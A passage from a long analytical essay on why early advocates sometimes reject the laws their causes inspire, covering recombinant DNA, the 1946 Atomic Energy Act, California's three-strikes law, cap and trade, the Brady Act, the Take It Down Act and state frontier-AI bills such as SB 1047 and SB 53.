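The signatories took different positions on regulation. TIME's *Tinkering with Life* reported that Norton Zinder asked senators to act with "extreme care" and without haste. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, came to regret having backed the pause and campaigned against any legislation, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*. Maxine Singer, who had helped organize Asilomar, urged in a March 1977 letter to a colleague facing a local controversy that the guidelines cover private industry, with federal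 rather than local oversight (Singer, 1977).

Kennedy withdrew his support for his own bill in the autumn of 1977. The Harvard Crimson's *Gene Envy* (1977) attributed this to the scientists' campaign. House staff then drafted a two-year interim law that would have done no more than extend the guidelines to everyone. Zimmerman, one of those staff members, complained in his summary, *The Recombinant DNA Act*, that some scientists had wrongly taken federal involvement to mean repression. Congress did not pass that bill either. The National Library of Medicine's history says that no state or local control became law, but the Cambridge ordinance did.

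Critics accused the scientists of protecting their own interests. George Wald, a Harvard biologist and Nobel laureate, pointed out that some pioneers of the technique sat on the boards of companies that hoped to profit from it. In *Dealing With Experts*, an article in a radical science magazine, Park and Thacher (1977) noted that Stanford and the University of California had applied for patents, and that publications and appointments depended on moving fast. Boyer had co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. The Crimson described junior faculty members at Harvard who feared that objecting to senior colleagues' research would hurt their careers.

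These were real interests, but they existed in 1974 too, when the same people stopped their own experiments. They explain why scientists examined the case against regulation so eagerly, and perhaps why dissenters kept quiet, but they don't show that the case was wrong. In *The recombinant DNA controversy*, Berg and Singer (1995) reported that millions of experiments had produced no documented hazard to public health. In 1977, though, Jonathan King of MIT had good reason to ask for a proper program of risk assessment before anyone relaxed the rules, since most of those judging the danger also wanted to do the research.

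### The physicists and the Army's bill

Thirty years earlier, physicists had fought a bill on atomic energy, and Congress passed a different one. Leo Szilard had helped write the 1939 letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that warned President Roosevelt about atomic bombs. By the summer of 1945, Szilard and other scientists in Chicago were warning that the weapons they had helped build could start an arms race, but like the biologists, they had not drafted a law.

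The Army helped draft the May-Johnson bill of October 1945, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. The bill would have kept a large military role in nuclear research during peacetime. A scientist who broke its security rules could have faced ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine.

Physicists' views of the bill differed by rank and workplace. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* reports that Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and, with some misgivings, Robert Oppenheimer found it acceptable. Many scientists at the Chicago laboratory and at Oak Ridge, the uranium plant in Tennessee, did not. They had put up with military secrecy during the war and expected to discuss their work freely afterward.

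The scientists wrote to Congress, spoke to reporters and organized a campaign in Washington. The House Military Affairs Committee received so many protests that it began to revise the bill. TIME's *The Guilty Men* reported that some of the scientists talked of breaking the Army's security rules to force a showdown. The magazine attributed their opposition to guilt about the bomb. Self-interest is at least as plausible, since they would have faced the penalties.

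Senator Arthur Vandenberg held up the bill in the Senate, and President Truman withdrew his support. In December, Senator Brien McMahon introduced a substitute that put a civilian commission in charge and, in its first form, largely matched the scientists' views. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, then opposed the substitute. According to Atomic Archive, he objected to its weak security and the military's small role.

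The McMahon bill also changed. In February 1946 newspapers reported that a Soviet spy ring had obtained atomic information in Canada, and senators tightened the secrecy provisions. The act that Truman signed on 1 August kept civilian control but added a committee through which the military could contest the commission's decisions. It also treated nearly all information about atomic weapons as secret from the moment anyone produced it, and allowed a death sentence for passing secrets with intent to injure the United States. These penalties were harsher than the ones the scientists had fought in October. Most of the scientists' movement accepted the act anyway, because civilian control had been their main demand.

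### A murdered girl's father and the three-strikes law

Marc Klaas seems at first to be the clearest example of a founder who changed sides. In October 1993, a man with a long criminal record kidnapped Klaas's 12-year-old daughter Polly from a sleepover in Petaluma, California, and murdered her. Within months the state passed a "three strikes" law, which sharply lengthened sentences for repeat offenders. By the autumn of 1994, Klaas was the main public opponent of a ballot measure to entrench it.

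Mike Reynolds, a wedding photographer in Fresno, devised the law, not Klaas. He did so after a robber with a prison record shot and killed his 18-year-old daughter, Kimber, in June 1992. According to the Los Angeles Times' *'Three Strikes'*, judges, lawyers and people in the state attorney general's office helped him draw up the proposal. He was collecting signatures for a ballot measure when searchers found Polly's body, and within hours he was collecting them in her home town.

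California listed about 30 serious or violent felonies, from murder to residential burglary. Under Reynolds's law, a person with one of these on their record received double the normal sentence for any new felony, and a person with two received at least 25 years to life. The new felony could be any of the more than 500 in the state. A man who burgled two homes in his twenties and then, at 40, wrote a bad check large enough to count as a felony could spend the rest of his life in prison.

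In January 1994 Klaas was a prominent backer of the idea. Over the next few weeks he concluded that it went too far, and he endorsed a competing bill from the state's district attorneys. That bill, named after Polly, reserved life sentences for repeat violent felons. It stalled in the state Senate. Reynolds's bill passed unchanged, and the governor signed it in March.

Proposition 184, on the ballot that November, had the same wording as the law. Its only legal effect was that the legislature would need a two-thirds vote to amend the law instead of a simple majority. Reynolds wanted that protection because he trusted almost nothing legislators did. Klaas signed the official ballot argument against the proposition and told a debate audience, "I have had my stereo stolen. I have had my daughter murdered." He said he knew the difference, and that stereos could be replaced.

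He also argued that it cost too much. Prison officials forecast that the state would need 25 more prisons, at about $200 million each, and would hold 232,000 prisoners by the turn of the century. The actual number in 2000 was about 160,000. By the end of September, the supporters' campaign had raised more than $1 million, while the opponents had raised $13,855. The measure passed with 71.8 percent of the vote, according to the *Proposition Summary* (1994).

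Klaas had objected that the third strike could be a minor felony, and had backed a bill that corrected this. Reynolds said he did not understand Klaas's opposition and attributed it to personal animosity, perhaps a "me-too syndrome" over the success of his own campaign, but there is little reason to accept that explanation.

The campaign could use Polly Klaas's name whatever her father, Marc, thought of the proposal. Reynolds was the original advocate, and the law matched his proposal word for word. Marc Klaas was an early supporter whose daughter's death had drawn attention to the proposal. Pew Charitable Trusts' *California reconsiders three strikes* (2012) likewise attributes the draft to Kimber's death and the state's decision to act to Polly's.

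Klaas's later views make him even harder to classify. He and his father, Joe Klaas, had both opposed the original law, as The San Diego Union-Tribune's *'3 strikes' campaign splits Klaas family* (2004) recounts. But in 2004 Klaas opposed Proposition 66, which would have narrowed the law, while his father campaigned for it. Voters rejected the measure. In 2012 they passed Proposition 36, which generally limited life sentences to people whose third felony was serious or violent. That brought the law closer to what Klaas had wanted in early 1994.

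### James Hansen and cap and trade

The climate scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee in 1988 that global warming had already begun. His testimony did more than any other to bring the subject to public attention. In June 2009, the House of Representatives passed the first American bill to limit greenhouse gases across most of the economy, while Hansen campaigned against it.

The American Clean Energy and Security Act, usually called Waxman-Markey after its two sponsors, used cap and trade. The government would limit total emissions, lower the limit each year, and issue permits that added up to it. A company would need a permit for each ton it emitted and could buy permits from companies that had cut their emissions cheaply. Hansen had hoped as early as May that the bill would fail, according to *Hansen hopes lawmakers' cap-and-trade approach to climate will fail* (Gronewold, 2009).

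He set out his reasons in July. Hansen (2009), in *Guest Post by Jim Hansen*, made four main complaints.

Hansen's first objection was that the bill would trade away the Environmental Protection Agency's power to regulate carbon dioxide from power plants under the Clean Air Act. He overstated this somewhat, since the bill set its own standards for new coal plants, but the agency would have lost a power it could use without going back to Congress.

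He also thought the bill was too weak. He calculated that it would cut emissions by only 13 percent between 2009 and 2020, and companies could avoid some of those cuts by buying "offsets". For example, a power company could pay the owners of a forest abroad not to cut it down, and count the carbon in the trees as its own reduction. If the loggers then moved to the next valley, the company would go on emitting and the forest cover would shrink just as fast.

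He also complained that traders could speculate in permits and that, because the permit price would move with the market, a business choosing a new boiler couldn't know what carbon would cost in ten years.

Hansen wanted a fee on coal, oil and gas at the mine or port, rising every year, and all the money returned to the public in equal shares. At $115 per ton of carbon dioxide, he estimated, each adult would get $2,000 to $3,000 a year, and a family with two children $6,000 to $9,000. His estimate is roughly consistent with 2009 emissions. The United States emitted about 5.4 billion tons from fossil fuels that year, so the fee would have raised around $620 billion. Divided among some 230 million adults, with half a share for each child, that comes to about $2,300 per adult and $7,000 for the family. If the fee raised that family's costs by $5,000, it would still be $2,000 better off, and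 it would gain more by using less fuel. The payments would shrink as the fee achieved its purpose of cutting emissions.

Most large environmental organizations supported the bill, and some had promoted emissions trading for decades, so other founders of the climate cause got roughly the mechanism they had asked for. Friends of the Earth, which The New York Times' *Does NASA's James Hansen Still Matter in Climate Debate?* (2009) described as one of the few environmental groups critical of the bill, sponsored a July briefing at which Hansen was due to speak. Some environmental enforcement lawyers who had worked with a cap-and-trade program in California agreed with him. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Cap-and-trade does more harm than good* (2009), they argued that the bill would disable efforts to cut emissions for at least a decade.

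Hansen's critics accused him of perfectionism. By his own account, leaders of big environmental organizations called him naive, suggested that he stick to climate modeling, and wanted to pass any bill at once and improve it later. He replied that the naive people were those who thought they were driving the process when fossil fuel companies were. The details of the bill support his reply, since it had gained many concessions to industry on its way through the House, but his reply doesn't explain why the same companies would have let a rising fee through.

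The Senate never voted on Waxman-Markey, and its leaders gave up on a climate bill in July 2010. They lacked the 60 votes needed because nearly all Republicans and several Democrats from coal and manufacturing states were against it. Hansen's opposition probably made little difference to those senators. Congress has not passed a carbon fee either, and in 2022 the Supreme Court narrowed the Clean Air Act power he had wanted to save.

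### The Bradys and a shrinking handgun bill

Jim and Sarah Brady accepted compromises that other campaigners might have treated as defeats. Jim Brady was President Reagan's press secretary when John Hinckley shot both men in March 1981, leaving Brady with permanent brain damage. Hinckley had bought the revolver at a Dallas pawnshop and given a false address. Sarah Brady joined the campaign group Handgun Control, Inc., and argued that a waiting period would have given the police time to notice the false address.

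The first Brady bill, in 1987, proposed a seven-day wait before a dealer could hand over a handgun. Police could use the week to check the buyer's record but didn't have to. The National Rifle Association opposed the bill, and in 1988 the House voted to replace the wait with a study of instant checks. In 1991 the House passed the Brady bill as a separate bill, while the Senate passed its version as part of a larger crime bill. House and Senate negotiators put the handgun provisions into the final crime bill, which stalled in the Senate.

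By the time President Clinton signed the Brady Handgun Violence Prevention Act on 30 November 1993, the waiting period was five business days and would expire after five years. An instant computer check, which the bill's opponents had promoted as an alternative, would then replace it. Private sellers, including many at gun shows, did not have to check buyers. The act was stronger than the original bill in one respect, because it required local police to make a reasonable effort to check each buyer.

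The Bradys supported the final text and were beside Clinton when he signed it. Within months, Handgun Control was promoting a second bill that would have required a licence to buy a handgun, and Sarah Brady campaigned for the 1994 ban on certain semi-automatic weapons.

Other gun control advocates shared some of Hansen's impatience. Josh Sugarmann, who had worked for the National Coalition to Ban Handguns, argued in the *Washington Monthly* in 1987 that waiting periods would do little, because most killers could pass a check, and that only a ban would work. Later evidence gives him some support. In 2000 the economists Jens Ludwig and Philip Cook compared states where the act changed the rules with states that already had similar ones. They found no detectable effect on homicide, though gun suicides among people aged 55 and over fell.

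The Bradys conceded a lot, but the act was no worse for them than having no law. Klaas, by contrast, thought the three-strikes law would imprison the wrong people, and Hansen thought Waxman-Markey would take away a power the government already had. The Bradys could treat each concession as something to win back later, and unlike Berg, they didn't need to change their minds about what caused the problem.

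### Why a list of reversals gives no frequency

People remember Klaas's debates with Reynolds because two bereaved fathers on opposite sides make a striking story. They remember the Bradys for the shooting and the law, but hardly anyone remembers that the wait shrank from seven days to five business days, or that the Bradys accepted the change. An advocate who dislikes a bill writes letters, gives interviews and testifies, and so leaves more of a record than one who finds it tolerable, signs a joint statement and moves on to the next campaign.

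Selective coverage can make rejection look much more common than it is. Suppose, hypothetically, that Congress passes 200 laws with identifiable founders, and the founders reject 20 of them, or 10 percent. Journalists and historians write a memorable account of half the rejections but only one in 20 acceptances. The written record then contains 10 rejections and 9 acceptances, and someone who read all of it would conclude that founders reject more than half of the laws they inspire.

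The odds of a rejection in the record equal the true odds multiplied by the ratio of a rejection's chance of being remembered to a non-rejection's. Here the true odds are 20 to 180, or 1 to 9, and a rejection is ten times as likely to be remembered, so the odds in the record are 10 to 9. A historian who knew that ratio could work backwards to the true odds, but nobody knows it. A writer who searches only for rejections can't calculate any odds, because every case the search finds is a rejection.

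People also mistake famous cases for the same kind of reversal. Berg and the atomic scientists had warned of a danger without proposing a statute. Klaas joined someone else's campaign, and Hansen favored a rival remedy. None of them had watched Congress alter a bill of their own, as CCRI did with its model law. Close matches may therefore be rare, or they may involve obscure groups whose objections nobody reported.

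A fair sample would start with bills rather than people. A researcher could take every bill in several policy areas that passed at least one committee over, say, 20 years. Committee passage is a better cut-off than enactment because a sample of enacted laws would leave out cases in which opponents may have helped to defeat a bill, such as Waxman-Markey and the DNA bills.

For each bill, the researcher would then list the early advocates and their first requests before learning their final positions. A second person, who had not seen the first requests, would record each group's position on the bill's final version as support, partial opposition, full opposition or silence. Silence needs its own category because some groups run out of money or close before a law passes, and counting them as satisfied would understate the number of breaks.

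The sample would have to be fairly large. If founders fully opposed 10 bills out of 100, the true rate could plausibly be about 5 to 18 percent. Comparing internet bills with crime bills would require several hundred bills, and someone would have to read the old testimony for each.

Two studies come close to this design. For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and four other political scientists chose Washington lobbyists at random, weighted by how active they were, and asked each one about a recent issue. They followed the resulting 98 issues, most of which newspaper readers would not have heard of, for four years and found that nothing had changed on about six in ten. Paul Burstein's *American Public Opinion, Advocacy, and Policy in Congress* (2014) drew a random sample of 60 policy proposals before Congress and traced each one's history.

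Neither study's cases were chosen by outcome, so both are far better guides to ordinary politics than any collection of famous disputes. But neither was designed to compare what a cause's first advocates asked for with their view of the final text, so neither gives a rate of reversal. A sample that begins with registered lobbyists would also miss many founders, such as Klaas, who had no lobbyist in early 1994, and Holly Jacobs, who had none when she carried her binder to Franks's office.

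## Why do bills move away from what their first advocates asked for?

Nobody knows how often early advocates reject the laws they inspire, but political scientists have described several ways a bill can move away from what those advocates first asked for. Two or three of these often happen at once. Each leaves different evidence in drafts, endorsement lists and dates, so a researcher can sometimes tell which was responsible.

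### New allies with their own idea of the problem

The American political scientist E. E. Schattschneider argues in *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope* (1957) that the outcome of a political fight depends largely on who joins it. If Harry intervenes in a quarrel between Tom and Dick, he changes the quarrel no matter what he does. People losing a private dispute are the most likely to bring in outsiders, often by appealing to the government. Holly Jacobs was losing such a dispute, with a former partner and several hundred websites, when she took her binder to Mary Anne Franks.

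A bill needs a majority, so its sponsor asks each hesitant group what would win its support. Each group has its own idea of what the dispute is about, and Schattschneider called the definition of the alternatives "the supreme instrument of power". The legislators who supply the last ten votes can therefore have more say over the text than the people who started the campaign. For example, the stalking charity behind the imaginary Tracker Alert Act might find that the legislators it still needs care mainly about car theft, and that its bill now requires manufacturers to give location records to the police.

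Evidence of this mechanism is a new provision that appears at about the same time as a new backer who was already asking for something like it. The first advocates' clauses usually survive, because existing supporters still want them.

A wider coalition can also bring a bill closer to what its first advocates wanted. In 2026, House Republicans sought Frank Pallone's agreement to the children's online safety package, and he, like the bereaved parents, wanted states to keep their powers. Schattschneider thought it is the weak who want more people in a conflict. But businesses can join too, and Hanegraaff, Berkhout and Wonka, in *'If a Fight Starts, Watch the Crowd'*, treat the common belief that a wider conflict reduces the advantage of business as an assumption that needs testing.

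### Solutions that were waiting for a problem

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) describes policymaking as separate streams. As DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis summarize it, problems, policy proposals and politics each develop on their own, and occasionally a brief "policy window" lets someone join them. A scandal or an election that changes who is in charge can open one, and a sponsor then needs a bill quickly. Writing a good bill takes years, so the sponsor takes a proposal that somebody has already finished.

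That proposal may have been written for another purpose. In a passage reproduced on the University of Utah's *Garbage Can* page, Kingdon describes people who promote solutions to protect their jobs or expand their units, "not because the solutions are generated in response to a problem".

Politicians sometimes also look for problems. After a hard re-election campaign in 1962, Senator Warren Magnuson's staff looked for an issue for him to champion. Abraham Ribicoff, a junior senator on Magnuson's committee, had a car safety bill that was making no progress. Magnuson, the committee's chair, introduced his own bill with much of Ribicoff's language and got it passed in 1966, as LegBranch's *Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made* recounts.

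A ready-made solution is older than the problem it is applied to, and its supporters have already proposed it for something else. Removal on notice is certainly older than the deepfake problem, since Congress adopted it for copyright in 1998. Becca Branum of CDT told DiResta and colleagues she fears that legislators might in turn copy the 48-hour rule for other kinds of content, where people agree much less about what should be removed.

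This mechanism can also help a cause's first advocates. CCRI had been circulating a finished criminal bill for a decade when fabricated images, a somewhat different problem, gave it a chance to advance the bill.

### Text carried inside a larger bill

Members introduce about 10,000 bills in a typical Congress, and about 300 become law. Committee leaders and the majority party control most of those places, so other members often do better by getting their text into someone else's bill. *More Effective Than We Thought* (Casas Salleras, Denny and Wilkerson, 2019) calls such proposals "hitchhikers". In their LegBranch article, they compare their method for finding hitchhikers to plagiarism detection, since it looks for the text of one bill inside another.

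One study found that "hitchhikers", bills enacted as part of other bills, made up about half of the bills that became law over two decades. More Senate bills became law inside House bills than on their own. Counting hitchhikers doubled the number of members with at least one legislative success, many of them from the minority party. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 is a dramatic example of a larger bill used to carry other legislation. The 900-page law started as a seven-page proposal on mortgage assistance for service members.

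The estimate of one half is probably low, because it leaves out bills that Congress enacted only in part or in a later Congress. Hitchhiking, in which a bill becomes law inside another measure, has also become more common. In *Where Bills Die in the U.S. Senate*, Volden and Wiseman (2024) counted 36 Senate bills that got past the committee stage and became law this way in the Congress of 2017–2019, and 102 in the Congress of 2021–2023.

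A proposal added to a larger bill may become law almost word for word and still disappoint the people who wrote it, because they have to accept the rest of the bill. Some of the other provisions are added very late. Political scientist Jeremy Gelman traced the ideas in seven landmark laws back to their first versions in Congress. About 15 percent had entered at the end of the process, when it was impossible to identify a sponsor, according to the Center for Effective Lawmaking's *The (Sometimes Untraceable) Origins of Policy Ideas in Congress*. *Frankenstein's bills* (Kellogg, 2026), an Oxford master's thesis, argues that legislators exploit the fact that voters notice a bill's title and main provisions but often miss the others.

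When the founders' bill passes as part of a larger act, their section survives nearly intact, and the part they object to is elsewhere in the act. Casas Salleras and colleagues see an advantage in the low visibility of these "hitchhikers", because members probably judge them more on their merits and less on party lines. Volden and Wiseman worry about the loss of transparency. Both effects seem likely, and an advocate with a good but unglamorous proposal may gain more from the low visibility than the public loses in transparency.

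### Companies that want a rule and companies that can live with one

In 1983 Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the FTC, published *Bootleggers and Baptists*, a short theory of why odd rules survive. As a government economist in the 1970s, he had reviewed proposed regulations that looked wasteful, and was surprised to find that industry representatives were sometimes afraid he would succeed in getting rid of them. The theory is named after two groups that support laws closing bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws because they disapprove of drinking, and bootleggers do because their legal competitors are closed that day. Regulators like the laws too, because they are easy to administer.

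The first advocates lose some of what they wanted when legislators choose among the rules that would serve their aim. A Baptist who wants people to drink less might want both a Sunday closing law and police raids on illegal stills. Bootleggers support only the closing law, so it passes more easily than a law that pays for raids. If this mechanism is at work, the company backing a rule asked for it voluntarily, and the rule costs its competitors more than it costs the company.

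A company may also endorse a rule it would rather not have. If Congress seems determined to act, the company can accept a duty it can meet cheaply and hope that legislators then lose interest in a costly one. The tracker manufacturers would be doing this if they offered to disable reported devices to avoid building automatic warnings.

A bootlegger and a reluctant company both sign the endorsement list, but their histories can reveal their different motives. The reluctant company signs late, after hearings or bills that threaten it. It accepts a duty close to what it already does and keeps opposing the expensive alternative.

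### Reasons on the advocates' side

Sometimes advocates break with a bill mainly because, after a decade of work on one problem, they notice things in it that members of Congress miss. Franks's objection to the exemption for people who publish images of themselves is an example. Such objections concern particular words, usually come with a suggested fix, and should disappear if the sponsor adopts it. Experts can be wrong about drafting, as Franks seems to have been about which websites the act covers.

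Advocates can also lose control of their issue. Schattschneider thought that the greatest danger to a developing conflict was a "flank attack" by bigger, irrelevant conflicts that take over the public's attention. Franks had a similar fear that people would use a nonpolitical issue for political ends. Rewording a bill can't fully answer that objection, because the objection is about who is using the bill.

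A third, less flattering possibility is that a group's leaders find it safer to refuse a settlement because donors and members who joined to fight may punish the group for accepting one. EFF's retreat from Washington politics, after some members felt betrayed by its support for the 1994 wiretap law, partly fits this, though critics had accused it of the opposite, softening its position to suit corporate donors. These incentives are clearest when a group keeps fighting a bill after the sponsor has removed what the group said it objected to. The parents in ParentsSOS did not do this. When the House changed the clause on state laws, they thanked the bill's authors and kept asking for the duty of care.

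### Did the bill change, or did the advocates?

Asking whether advocates would still support their own first proposal helps show whether they or the bill changed. Paul Berg would not have supported his by 1979, because he no longer believed in the danger. Franks was still asking for the criminal section in 2025, so in her case the bill had changed. Marc Klaas is a clearer example than Berg of an advocate who changed his mind, because the text of the three-strikes law was the same when he turned against it as when he supported it.

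Sometimes the institutions around a bill change while its text and its advocates stay the same. Adam Conner told the podcast that FTC enforcement had long been a relatively safe point of agreement between the parties on technology bills, because the FTC was an independent agency with commissioners from both. By the time the House voted on the Take It Down Act, Trump had moved to fire the Democratic commissioners, and the chairman had said he would follow the president's instructions. Someone could reasonably have accepted the FTC's role when Cruz introduced the bill in June 2024 and objected to the same words in April 2025. Franks's complaint about selective enforcement is partly about this change, but she also complained that the removal section has no penalty for lying, which was a defect under any commission.

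### Why the broad intimate-image bill passed

After failing for years to enact a narrow criminal law on intimate images, Congress passed a much broader one almost unanimously. Franks found the sudden agreement "very suspicious". She thought political usefulness explained much of it, though she did not accuse the sponsors or most supporters of bad faith.

The sequence of votes helps explain this. The House had passed the narrow SHIELD Act in 2021 as part of a larger bill. A senator blocked it on 6 March 2024 but said they shared the sponsors' goal, according to Vote Smart's *Floor Speech* (2024). The Senate passed it without objection on 10 July, according to Inside Privacy's *U.S. Senate Passes SHIELD Act to Criminalize Distribution of Private Intimate Images*. Nobody objected either when the Senate took up the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of fabricated images sue, on 23 July, as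 the Congressional Record's *Disrupt Explicit Forged Images and Non-Consensual Edits Act of 2024* (2024) shows. The Senate first passed the Take It Down Act on 3 December, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bill Targeting Deepfake Porn Unanimously Passes Senate* (2024).

Senators approved the narrow bill before the broad one, and each chamber had passed the narrow text at some point, though never in the same Congress. None of the three bills became law in 2024, which was fairly ordinary. In the divided Congress of 2019–2021, Volden and Wiseman's figures show that 21 percent of Senate bills that got past committee became law on their own, and another 25 percent passed the Senate but went no further. A bill that had passed the Senate therefore had slightly less than an even chance of becoming law on its own. Under unified government in 2021–2023, the figures were 29 and 16 percent, or nearly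 two chances in three. Congress was divided again in 2023–2025, but the Take It Down Act passed under unified government.

This leaves two things to explain: why senators stopped blocking these bills in 2024, and why the House acted in 2025.

Conner's explanation works well for the Senate. He pointed to years of advocacy and to AI, which had brought the problem into schools. Franks replied that victims had told compelling stories for a decade without success, which is true, but AI fakes of schoolgirls were new. She also said the narrow bill came close to passing almost every year, and a bill that close needs only a small push. Deepfakes may not have supplied all of that push, since the SHIELD Act was mainly about real images. In the March debate, Senator John Cornyn presented it as one of six child-protection bills and cited 32 million reports of suspected child exploitation in a year (Congressional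 Record, 2024). General alarm about children's safety online may have mattered as much as AI. We can't tell from the votes which mattered more, because the best-known victims of the new tools were teenagers.

Political usefulness is a poor explanation for the Senate votes. Democrats controlled the Senate when it first passed the Take It Down Act, although Trump had just won the election. The Senate passed it again in February 2025, before Melania Trump held her first event for the bill and before Trump told Congress that he planned to use it himself.

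The First Lady's support is a much better explanation for the bill's progress in the House. A spokesperson for Senator Ted Cruz told Chow (2025), in *Inside the First Major U.S. Bill Tackling AI Harms—and Deepfake Abuse*, that her support was crucial in getting the bill floor time quickly. An aide to a Republican senator has reason to flatter the White House, but the timing fits the claim, since a House committee approved the bill in early April, about a month after her event. Republicans also held both chambers by then, and Cruz had become chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, where his staff worked hard to recruit supporters. All of these factors favored passage, and one vote can't show how much each contributed.

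There is little evidence for the darker version of Franks's suspicion, that people backed the bill in order to use it against speech. Trump's remark to Congress shows that he saw it could be used that way, and Miers reports that the FTC's chairman later tweeted enthusiastically about enforcing the act with the Department of Homeland Security. But an official may welcome a power he had no part in creating. In December 2024, Trump had also helped to kill the spending deal that contained the bill. Even if he was objecting to other parts of the deal, that would be odd if he wanted to use the bill against speech.

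Several other explanations compare the Take It Down Act with the wrong bills. Conner noted that it was narrower than KOSA, and Branum noted that it was probably cheaper for platforms to implement. Brookings' *Addressing overlooked AI harms beyond the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) contrasts it with more than 150 other AI bills, many about less visible harms such as biased hiring software. These comparisons help explain why the act passed when KOSA did not, but not why it passed when the SHIELD Act did not, because the SHIELD Act was even narrower, addressed an equally visible harm, and cost platforms nothing.

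### Where the removal rule came from

The removal rule stayed in the bill partly because it placed little burden on platforms. Conner pointed out that Facebook already banned intimate images, so the act required little new from large companies. Sunny Gandhi of Encode told Chow that companies supported it largely because it left Section 230 alone and relied on the FTC instead. Franks opposed this kind of remedy and wanted to change Section 230, which the companies would have fought.

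The companies look more like reluctant signers than bootleggers. Cruz's staff had to persuade them, and *The Blueprint to Passing AI and Social Media Regulations* (Tutor, 2025), by a Heritage Foundation analyst, credits years of pressure, including 24 congressional hearings on children's online safety since 2019. The act burdens small sites more than large ones, which a bootlegger would like, but small platforms and dating apps endorsed it too, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Broad Coalition Urges Swift Passage of Sen. Cruz's TAKE IT DOWN Act*. The closest thing to a bootlegger may be Hive, which sells content-moderation software and signed a letter to House leaders with Meta, Google, Amazon and X (quoted in the committee's *Momentum Builds for TAKE IT DOWN Act*).

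That letter also thanked the president and the First Lady for their "vocal support". On the podcast, Franks considered whether companies had signed to please the White House, to avoid looking indifferent to victims, or because they expected a court to strike the rule down. The last reason looks less likely now, since the rule took effect on schedule in 2026. A signature alone is not enough to tell which of the other two applied.

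None of this explains who wanted the rule in the first place. The companies didn't ask for it, and it was hardly hidden in the bill, since the act is named after it. Schattschneider's explanation fits best. The families of Elliston Berry and Francesca Mani, another teenager whose classmates had made fake nudes of her, were new allies with their own complaint, that platforms ignored requests to remove images. Cruz's office drafted its bill in response.

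The criminal text that CCRI had promoted for years went into the same bill as the removal rule and became law with it, and House rules kept members from separating the two. A member who wanted only the narrow criminal law could get it by voting for the broad bill. That may explain the lopsided vote, but it also means the total doesn't show how many members wanted the removal rule. Finding out would take evidence from before the two were joined, such as House leaders' vote counts on the SHIELD Act in 2024 or companies' lobbying records on that bill.

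## Have AI safety advocates already rejected frontier AI bills?

The advocates' first full proposal on frontier AI is a public bill, so their later reactions are easier to judge than CCRI's. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator in California, introduced SB 1047, a bill on the most expensive AI models. Its sponsors, which formally backed the bill and helped shape it, were Encode, Economic Security Project Action, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the nonprofit behind the 2023 statement on extinction. After Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, most of its backers accepted much weaker state laws. In June 2026 Encode and several allied groups opposed a federal draft that was stronger than those laws, because it would have displaced them.

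### What the states kept of SB 1047

SB 1047 would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. Before training, developers would have had to write a safety protocol and build in a way to shut the model down completely. The bill also required them to take reasonable care that the model would not cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties or an attack that did $500 million of damage. In August 2024 legislators dropped a planned state agency and the penalties for perjury, and they limited the state's power to sue before harm occurred. The sponsors kept supporting the bill. Newsom vetoed it that September, arguing that it judged models by their size and cost and ignored whether they were used in risky settings.

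A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which Wiener also wrote. In December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act, by Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, after insisting on rewriting it along the lines of SB 53.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) | RAISE Act (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Duty of reasonable care against critical harm; the attorney general could sue for damages | No new liability for harm a model causes | No new liability for harm a model causes |
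| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None | None |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down fully | No such duty | No such duty |
| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30 percent for later violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

If a company spent $1 billion on computing to train a model and then breached its duties in a way that got someone killed, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to $100 million. SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, which would barely affect a company of that size.

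The loss of the duty of care probably matters more than the smaller fines. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, but the company decides what the framework demands. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, gives the example of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which complies by publishing a bare document that describes its safety practices in general terms. Bullock sees no realistic way for California to make xAI publish more, but he still thinks the law's light touch is a good thing.

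New York's bill lost more of its content between passage and signature. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Bores and Gounardes accepted the rewritten law and celebrated the signing.

Both laws were clearly weakened, but neither led safety advocates to reject it. Encode and the California arm of the Economic Security Project sponsored SB 53 even though it dropped most of what SB 1047 would have required. They could do this for the same reason Jim and Sarah Brady could accept a shorter waiting period for handguns. Neither state law took away anything the advocates already had or stopped them from asking for more the following year.

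Illinois soon gave advocates one of the provisions they had lost in California and New York. Its SB 315, which the legislature passed in 2026, requires developers to hire outside auditors. Bullock thinks those audits are well designed but fragile. The company pays the auditor, and the act requires only that the auditor follow accepted standards and have "demonstrated competence". It gives no state agency explicit power to write more detailed rules. An auditor who wants more business therefore has a reason to be lenient, and Bullock thinks the only incentive to be strict is the uncertain threat of a later lawsuit.

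### The fight over state laws in 2025

The advocates' reaction to the 2026 federal draft is hard to understand without the previous year's fight over state AI laws. In May 2025 a House committee added a ten-year moratorium on those laws to a large budget bill. It would have blocked state rules on hiring software and chatbots, as well as any on catastrophic risk, without putting anything in their place. Opponents included civil rights, consumer and children's groups. *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), a letter from a coalition that included the National Consumer Law Center, called the provision sweeping and pointed to state protections in housing, health care and policing.

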